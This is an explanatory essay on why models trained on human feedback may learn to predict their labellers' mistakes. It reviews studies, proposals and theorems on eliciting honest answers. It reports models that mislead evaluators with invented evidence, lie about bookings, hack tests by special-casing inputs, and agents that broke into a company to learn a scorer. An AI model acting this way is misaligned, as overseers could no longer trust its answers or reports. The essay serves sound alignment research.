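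The result also does not require a full labeller model, because the error rule "agree with users whose notes describe them as gullible" would produce the same behaviour. Williams and colleagues point out that a model usually has no information about which paid annotator will rate its answer, so it cannot exploit one annotator's peculiarities in this way. It could still exploit weaknesses that most annotators share.

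Such narrow behaviour was hard to detect. On standard tests for flattery and toxic language, the model trained with 2% gameable users scored no differently from the original. When every user was gameable, adding safety examples did little to prevent harmful behaviour, even when those examples made up 75% of the training data. Filtering out harmful conversations with another language model helped in some settings. In the booking task, it stopped the model from lying about bookings, but the model learned to talk users out of booking instead.

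### Graders who become worse at their job

The simulated users had the same weaknesses throughout training, and only the model's behaviour changed. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured a similar change with human evaluators. RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, usually given through a reward model.

Wen and colleagues used two tasks. In the first, the model read a passage of around 5,000 tokens (word fragments), chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. In the second, it wrote programs. For the question task, they compared a reward model trained on ratings of similar arguments with one trained on general chatbot preferences. For the programming task, they rewarded any solution that passed the two simplest tests, because evaluators in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests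 of their own.

They then hired 35 people to judge the answers, with up to three minutes for each, and ten students to judge the programs, with up to ten minutes for each. The evaluators did not know whether an item came from the model before or after training.

| Task and training reward | Increase in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Share of wrong answers approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, ratings of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
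| Questions, general chatbot preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Training barely improved the models' actual correctness. The paper's headline increases of 24% and 18% in the rate of wrong answers approved are in percentage points. In relative terms, evaluators approved over 50% more wrong answers after training. Wen and colleagues calculated these rates only on items the model got wrong both before and after training, so the increase does not come from a change in which items it got wrong.

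The trained models learned to select or invent supporting evidence for wrong answers. Their programs were harder to read and contained fewer of the common errors that people look for. An estimate of the evaluators' reliability made before training would therefore have far overstated their reliability afterwards. A labeller who approves one wrong answer in a hundred today may approve many more once a model has trained on those approvals.

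Wen and colleagues also trained models on the true measure of correctness. These models became more accurate, and when they were wrong, they misled people far less often. This comparison is good evidence that flaws in the reward, rather than reinforcement learning itself, caused the problem.

But these flaws were common. Evaluators approved between 30% and 47% of the wrong answers even before training, so the study is weak evidence about a careful grader with a 1% mistake rate. It also doesn't establish whether the models had the right answers and hid them. A probe that had almost perfectly detected deliberately planted flaws in another model did no better than chance on these wrong answers. The models could have produced these results by learning a few persuasive habits, each of them an error rule, without learning a model of the evaluators.

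### Reward hacking without wrong rewards

In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, ariana_azarbal, vgillioz and TurnTrout (2025) found experimentally that a model can also start exploiting its grader when the training data contains only honest answers. TurnTrout is the user name of Turner, whose training story assumed that perfect labels were not crucial.

The researchers gave GPT-4o-mini coding problems along with a few tests, one of which was wrong. An honest program fails the wrong test, while a hack passes it by treating that input as a special case. When the model was told to pass the tests even if this required special-casing, 28% of its answers were hacks. The researchers then sampled ten answers per problem, kept only the honest ones and checked them by hand, which left 146 examples. They removed the instruction and trained GPT-4o-mini on these examples, including the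 reasoning that preceded each program.

On new problems of the same kind, the model hacked significantly more often after training than before. When the researchers left the instruction in place during training, the hack rate fell, as one would expect from training on honest answers. *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* attributes the difference largely to the written reasoning. In its reasoning, the model mentioned the tests in 50% of the honest examples, stated an intention to pass them in 32% and noted that one was wrong in 20%. In some examples it considered special-casing the program before settling on the honest solution. Training reinforced this reasoning together with the honest program, and without the instruction, nothing else explained the reasoning.

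The same thing could happen with the hidden chair if a model predicts in its reasoning that the labeller would say "four" but still answers "five". A reward for the right answer would also reinforce the habit of predicting the labeller. A correct label can therefore strengthen part of a labeller model, even though a break-even calculation would include no saving for that label.

Readers raised several objections:

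- The reasoning was suspicious enough that the result may not be surprising. One reader gave an 80% probability that removing examples with a stated intention to pass the tests would at least halve the effect on other models.
- Nobody had trained a model on the programs alone, which would show how much of the effect comes from the reasoning. Several readers expected it to mostly disappear.
- The language model that judged the answers could have missed some hacks. The researchers replied that they had found two or three by hand and removed them. They had also seen the effect in a multiple-choice version that needed no judge.
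- The post compares the effect with ordinary training on nothing but hacks, which produced only slightly more hacking. One reader called this misleading, because the ordinary training kept the instruction to hack, so the model could learn to hack only when told to.

The effect also depended on the model. After training on the same honest answers, GPT-4o hacked more than before, but GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had already hacked often, hacked less. All three still hacked more than they did after training with the instruction. A model may learn mainly from the honest endings if it already considers hacking, and mainly from the reasoning if it rarely does.

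Turner took the result as support for his view that rewards reinforce whatever processing led to them. One commenter accepted that training reinforces the written reasoning but doubted that it must also reinforce the internal processing that produced it. The gradient favours whatever change most easily makes the written words more likely, and that change may strengthen a different computation from the original one.

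The experiment used ordinary fine-tuning on selected answers in a single type of coding task, and the unusual reasoning came from the instruction that encouraged hacking. It shows that reward hacking can have causes other than mistaken rewards, but the researchers write that this mechanism is almost certainly not why leading models hack today. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that the agents that broke into the company Hugging Face during an OpenAI evaluation seemed to have done so mainly to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked. This does not show what training caused that behaviour.

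## Training only on labels that can be trusted

If the labeller's mistakes fall on a small, recognisable part of the data, people can leave that part out. In the running example, they would discard the 5,000 hard questions and train on the 95,000 easy ones, which all have correct labels. Removing the mistakes would remove the pressure that the break-even calculation measures, although the experiment with honest coding answers suggests that a model could still learn to exploit its grader from correct labels.

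### What remains without the hard questions

On the easy questions, the intended model and the labeller model give the same answers. The saving s is therefore zero, so the condition s × n > d becomes 0 > d, and the amount of data no longer matters. The bias towards simplicity then favours the shorter model, which is the intended model if d is 9,000 bits, or the labeller model if d is −9,000 bits, as in Christiano's example. The discarded questions also include 4,000 with correct labels, some of which would have counted against a labeller model that expects too many mistakes.

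A real filter will miss some hard questions. Suppose it removes 90% of them at random, which leaves 500 hard questions with 100 wrong labels. Predicting all 100 mistakes would save 361 bits, far less than the 9,000 bits a labeller model adds. If the mistakes are of ten kinds, no 300-bit error rule would save more bits than it adds either. But the saving grows with the data, and the labeller model breaks even once people have collected about 2.5 million questions, ten times the 249,000 needed without the filter.

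People also have to decide which questions are hard, and one option is to use a model's loss. *Principled Data Selection for Alignment* (2025) looks at pairs of chatbot replies, one preferred and one rejected. In its examples, the pairs with the lowest loss were well labelled, and the preferred reply was clearly better. Small and large models largely agreed on which pairs were easy.

However, the filter has to find the questions that are hard for the labeller, which may differ from those that are hard for a model. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (Kordi, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) compared the two kinds of difficulty on standard sets of questions. Most human measures, such as school grade or the number of reasoning steps, had little or no correlation with what was hard for language models. A model may easily count the chairs in a video where a hurried person misses one,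 so a filter based on the model's difficulty could keep the person's wrong label.

### From easy questions to hard ones

After training on easy questions, the model still has to answer hard ones. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, tested how well this works with language models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. They used questions ranging from primary school science to university physics, and measured

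(easy − untrained) / (hard − untrained),

where each term is the accuracy on hard questions after training on easy questions, on hard ones, or on none. If a model scores 50% without training, 60% after hard questions and 58% after easy ones, the easy questions have provided 80% of the benefit.

The result was usually between 70% and 100%. Training on easy questions could even work better when the hard ones had more labelling mistakes. Hase and colleagues note that people with or studying for a doctorate can get as many as 40% of specialised physics questions wrong. Their explanation for the result is that the models already have the relevant knowledge from pretraining, and easy questions are enough to bring it out.

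Newer results are less encouraging. Kordi and colleagues estimated the difficulty of each question from the answers of thousands of language models, using a formula from educational testing:

probability of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^(difficulty − ability)).

Researchers sorted each of six datasets into ten groups by difficulty, trained models of 1 to 14 billion parameters on one group at a time, and tested them on the others. Training helped most on groups of similar difficulty. The benefit shrank as the difference in difficulty grew, and when the difference was large, the models sometimes did worse than without any training.

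The two studies differ in more than their measure of difficulty. Each group in the newer study was only a tenth of a dataset, or about 76 questions for the smallest one, and the models had already learned to follow instructions, so the training may have added little. Dropping the hardest 5% of a dataset also leaves a much smaller gap between training and test questions than training on the easiest tenth. The gap is large for questions like the one about the vault, where nobody can check the answer.

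The hard questions in both studies had known answers, because the researchers had to grade the model's responses. A model that predicted what a well-informed person would write could therefore score as well as one that answered from its own knowledge. Good results show that a model can apply its abilities to harder questions, but they don't show what it would do on questions that people get wrong.

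Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, argue that the usual test datasets are also too favourable because they often contain no feature more salient than the truth. They built datasets with such a feature, unbalanced datasets, and datasets that include questions with no well-defined answer. They tested methods that train on easy questions and methods that use no labels. None did reliably well on any of the three challenges, and combining methods helped only partly. For a model trained on human writing, what people believe could be more salient than the truth.

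### Adding mistakes that someone has caught

In 2021, Christiano proposed keeping some of the difficult cases and correcting their labels. In his simple labelling process, a person who is present answers the question. In his careful one, people gather camera footage, answers from many witnesses and records from computer programs, and work out the best answer they can, possibly with help from AI systems. The model trains on a trusted set, where the simple process is right, plus added examples where the careful process has caught the simple one's mistake. Christiano suggested the added examples might amount to 10% of the trusted set.

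For the 95,000 easy questions, that would be 9,500 caught mistakes, more than three times the roughly 2,840 needed to overcome the labeller model's 9,000-bit advantage in Christiano's example. But the running example contains only 1,000 mistakes, so correcting all of them would not be enough. To find 9,500 mistakes at the same rate, people would have to label 950,000 questions and catch every error among the 47,500 hard ones. Christiano also allows examples in which a model invents a situation where the simple process would fail.

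He worries that the network will instead learn to predict the careful process. He puts the ordinary labeller at 1,000 bits, the careful process at 2,000 and the intended model at 10,000. The caught mistakes rule out a model of the ordinary labeller, but a model of the careful process fits every label and is 8,000 bits shorter than the intended model. It would also repeat any error the careful process misses, such as people's failure to notice the hidden chair even when they reviewed the video.

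### A network with two answers

Christiano proposed removing the intended model's disadvantage by changing how the network learns. The network gets two outputs, or heads. Ideally, one translates from the network's model of the world and the other predicts what a person would say. The first stage of learning sets both heads and part of the world model, but none of the facts about how people answer questions. The second stage fills in the rest, on the condition that the two heads agree on the trusted questions.

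The condition is meant to make the translation pay for itself. Christiano supposes that only one in 2^10,000 of the possible models of people would use language correctly. Requiring agreement with the translation excludes the others, which saves 10,000 bits when the network learns about people. This cancels the length of the translation, so the network with two heads costs no more than a labeller model alone. The caught mistakes can then decide between the possible pairs of heads:

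| Head that gives the answers | Other head | Bits beyond the world model | Fits the caught mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended model | Ordinary labeller | 1,000 | Yes |
| Intended model | Careful process | 2,000 | Yes |
| Careful process | Careful process | 2,000 | Yes |
| Careful process | Intended model | 2,000 | Yes |
| Ordinary labeller | Any | – | No |

The desired pair has a 1,000-bit advantage, but only if two assumptions hold. The first is that the careful process is harder to describe than the ordinary labeller. Christiano thought this might be true if the process relies on AI systems as large as the network itself, which the network cannot easily simulate. The second is that a network pairing the careful process with the ordinary labeller gains little from making the two agree. He called these assumptions "somewhat-heroic".

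Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher who worked with Christiano on the idea, examined the two-headed network in detail. In *Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers* (2021), he assumes every label is correct and looks for ways a bad model could still be simpler than the intended one.

Some of the problems he found come from how the bits are counted. Dividing the parameters between the two stages may itself take extra bits, a problem he calls bit-splitting. A bad model can also use the second stage to save bits in other ways, for example by requiring its world model to be logically consistent. The intended model can add the same requirement, but if the savings overlap, it may no longer recover all the bits that the translation takes. He calls this the composition problem.

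A more serious problem is that the condition applies only to the training data. A bad model could require the network to predict one half of each input from the other half. That requirement might determine most of the world model, including how people use language, leaving no complexity for agreement between the heads to save. Hubinger considered this probably the most damaging objection to the original version and tried to avoid it by requiring agreement on all possible inputs, not only those in the dataset.

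But people cannot understand all possible inputs, so the two heads should be allowed to disagree on some of them. The network then needs a check for whether a person should be able to understand a question. If the check only tests whether the person's answer matches the intended one, the condition is always met, and Hubinger had no satisfactory alternative. The network can also get around the condition with little added complexity by representing people as understanding nothing, so that the check allows every disagreement. Hubinger called this problem "rocks for brains" and judged it essentially fatal to the revised version.

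The network could also represent people as avoiding events that would make their answers hard to predict, such as choosing to live for a million years. He found a partial remedy, but it depends on a sampling step that is probably impossible in a neural network.

These objections apply only to the attempt to remove the bias towards the labeller. Mistakes that are caught still count against a model of the ordinary labeller. But without some way to remove the bias, more careful labelling may only produce a model of a more careful labeller.

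### Comparing answers and asking for explanations

Even careful labels will contain some mistakes, so Christiano suggested that people compare pairs of the model's answers instead of supplying answers themselves. They would add a comparison to the data only when they were confident that one answer was better. The comparisons would then do harm only if the model produced a good answer and people were confident that it was the worse of the two.

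In the chair example, a person who is unsure whether there are four chairs or five would skip that comparison, but could still mark both answers as better than "nine". The hard question would stay in the training data without penalising "five". But comparisons with "nine" do not favour the intended model over the labeller model, and a person who is wrongly sure there are four chairs will still reject "five". If people are sure in 100 of the 1,000 cases where they are wrong, the result is much like that of the filter that missed a tenth of the hard questions.

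Christiano would use the model's explanations to catch these confident mistakes. A mistake matters only if the model can tell why people made it, so people could question the model until it explains. It might point to the chair leg behind the sofa and note that someone counting quickly would miss it. People would only have to recognise the explanation as plausible. He acknowledged that a model might learn to invent explanations for human errors, and that this training would not penalise convincing ones. He hoped that a suitable bias would favour the intended model over one that invents explanations. The method works best if the model already answers honestly, because a labeller model could answer that there is no fifth chair, just as the labeller would.

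A reader of Hubinger's post doubted that trusted data of this kind would be enough for open questions. People can be sure how many chairs are in a room, but are less sure which of two answers to "How should I go about designing a chair?" is better. The reader argued that a model has to decide both what is true and which truths to mention, and that the second decision depends on human values. Hubinger was more optimistic that a model trained on narrow questions would generalise. Christiano replied that people could get the model to report facts, then use those facts in a debate about which answer is more useful.

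### How well people check a model that is usually right

Both the careful process and the explanations depend on people making good use of a model's help. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) tested this with people who knew that the model was usually but not always right. The two-choice questions covered law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language, and the model got 75% of them right.

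In one experiment, 192 people answered questions alone and then again after talking to the model. Their accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, still below the model's. Half also read arguments the model had written for both answers. The arguments gave no significant overall advantage, but they improved accuracy on the questions the model got wrong.

In another experiment, 106 people had about 20 minutes to research each question online. Those who received the model's suggestions on what to check were right 73% of the time, compared with 74% for those who did not. The difference was not significant. Both groups became more confident in the model's answers after their research, even when those answers were wrong.

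The participants were mostly not experts, the models were old, and the forms of help were simple, so a better process could do better. But the results suggest that such a process may end up about as accurate as the model that assists it. Someone who readily accepts a model's answers will accept false reports of a missed chair as well as true ones. People will be even more tempted to rely on a model that is right 99% of the time.

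### When correct feedback rewards honesty

In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) study what feedback can achieve in principle. They use causal influence diagrams, whose arrows show which facts, decisions and rewards affect which others. In their example, a system receives weather measurements and answers questions about the weather. Sunshine affects the measurements, but the developers have no direct record of it, so they cannot base their feedback directly on whether the sun was shining. The diagram therefore has no arrow from sunshine to the reward.

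In their terms, an answer is truthful if it is correct, and honest if it is the one the system considers most likely to be correct. Rewarding truthful answers encourages honesty because a system can expect the most reward from giving honest answers. They compare this to a football referee who relies on linesmen and earns a reward for each call that a perfect video review confirms. The referee's best policy is to report what he believes, even though he will sometimes be wrong. This may still be his best policy if the review makes unpredictable mistakes, just as random labelling mistakes do not favour the labeller model.

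Predictable mistakes change the result. Friedl and colleagues call a mistake learnable if, given what the system observes, the evaluator's most likely answer differs from the most likely truth. They call a system "robustly capable" if its answers earn the highest possible expected reward under every training distribution, meaning every assignment of probabilities to states of the world. They prove that if the evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training, every robustly capable system is dishonest. They call such a system an evaluation simulator because it gives the answer the evaluator believes.

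This theorem contains no mistake rate, because a system that earns the highest possible reward exploits even the rarest learnable mistake. It therefore can't be used to estimate how much data or training a real network would need. Its definition of a learnable mistake also excludes some mistakes that the break-even calculation counts. If the network can tell only that a question is hard, the most likely label is still the right one, so a missed chair would not count as learnable. An error rule that predicts the learnable mistakes would also earn the full reward, so the proof does not show that the system models its evaluator in general.

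Their impossibility theorem deals with training that contains no mistakes, as when people have removed every hard question. It assumes that:

- the training reward depends on whether the answer matches the evaluator's best guess;
- the evaluator makes no mistakes on the training distributions, but does on at least one other distribution;
- the training strategy is indifferent between systems that are robustly capable on the training distributions, meaning that, for all the developers know, it may produce any of them.

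Under these conditions, the strategy may produce the evaluation simulator instead of an honest system, because the simulator earns full reward throughout training. The theorem gives no probability for this outcome.

The paper's abstract claims more broadly that no feedback-based strategy that depends only on behaviour can guarantee an honest system, but the theorem covers only indifferent strategies. It applies as long as developers do not know whether d is positive or negative. If they knew that their learner's bias towards simplicity favoured the intended model, the strategy would not be indifferent.

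The model also leaves out the difficulty that worried Christiano most, which is translating the system's knowledge into human concepts. Friedl and colleagues assume that the system and the developers describe the world with the same variables, so no translation is needed. For future work, they suggest methods that give feedback based on a network's internal processing. Such feedback could distinguish two models that give the same answer to every training question.
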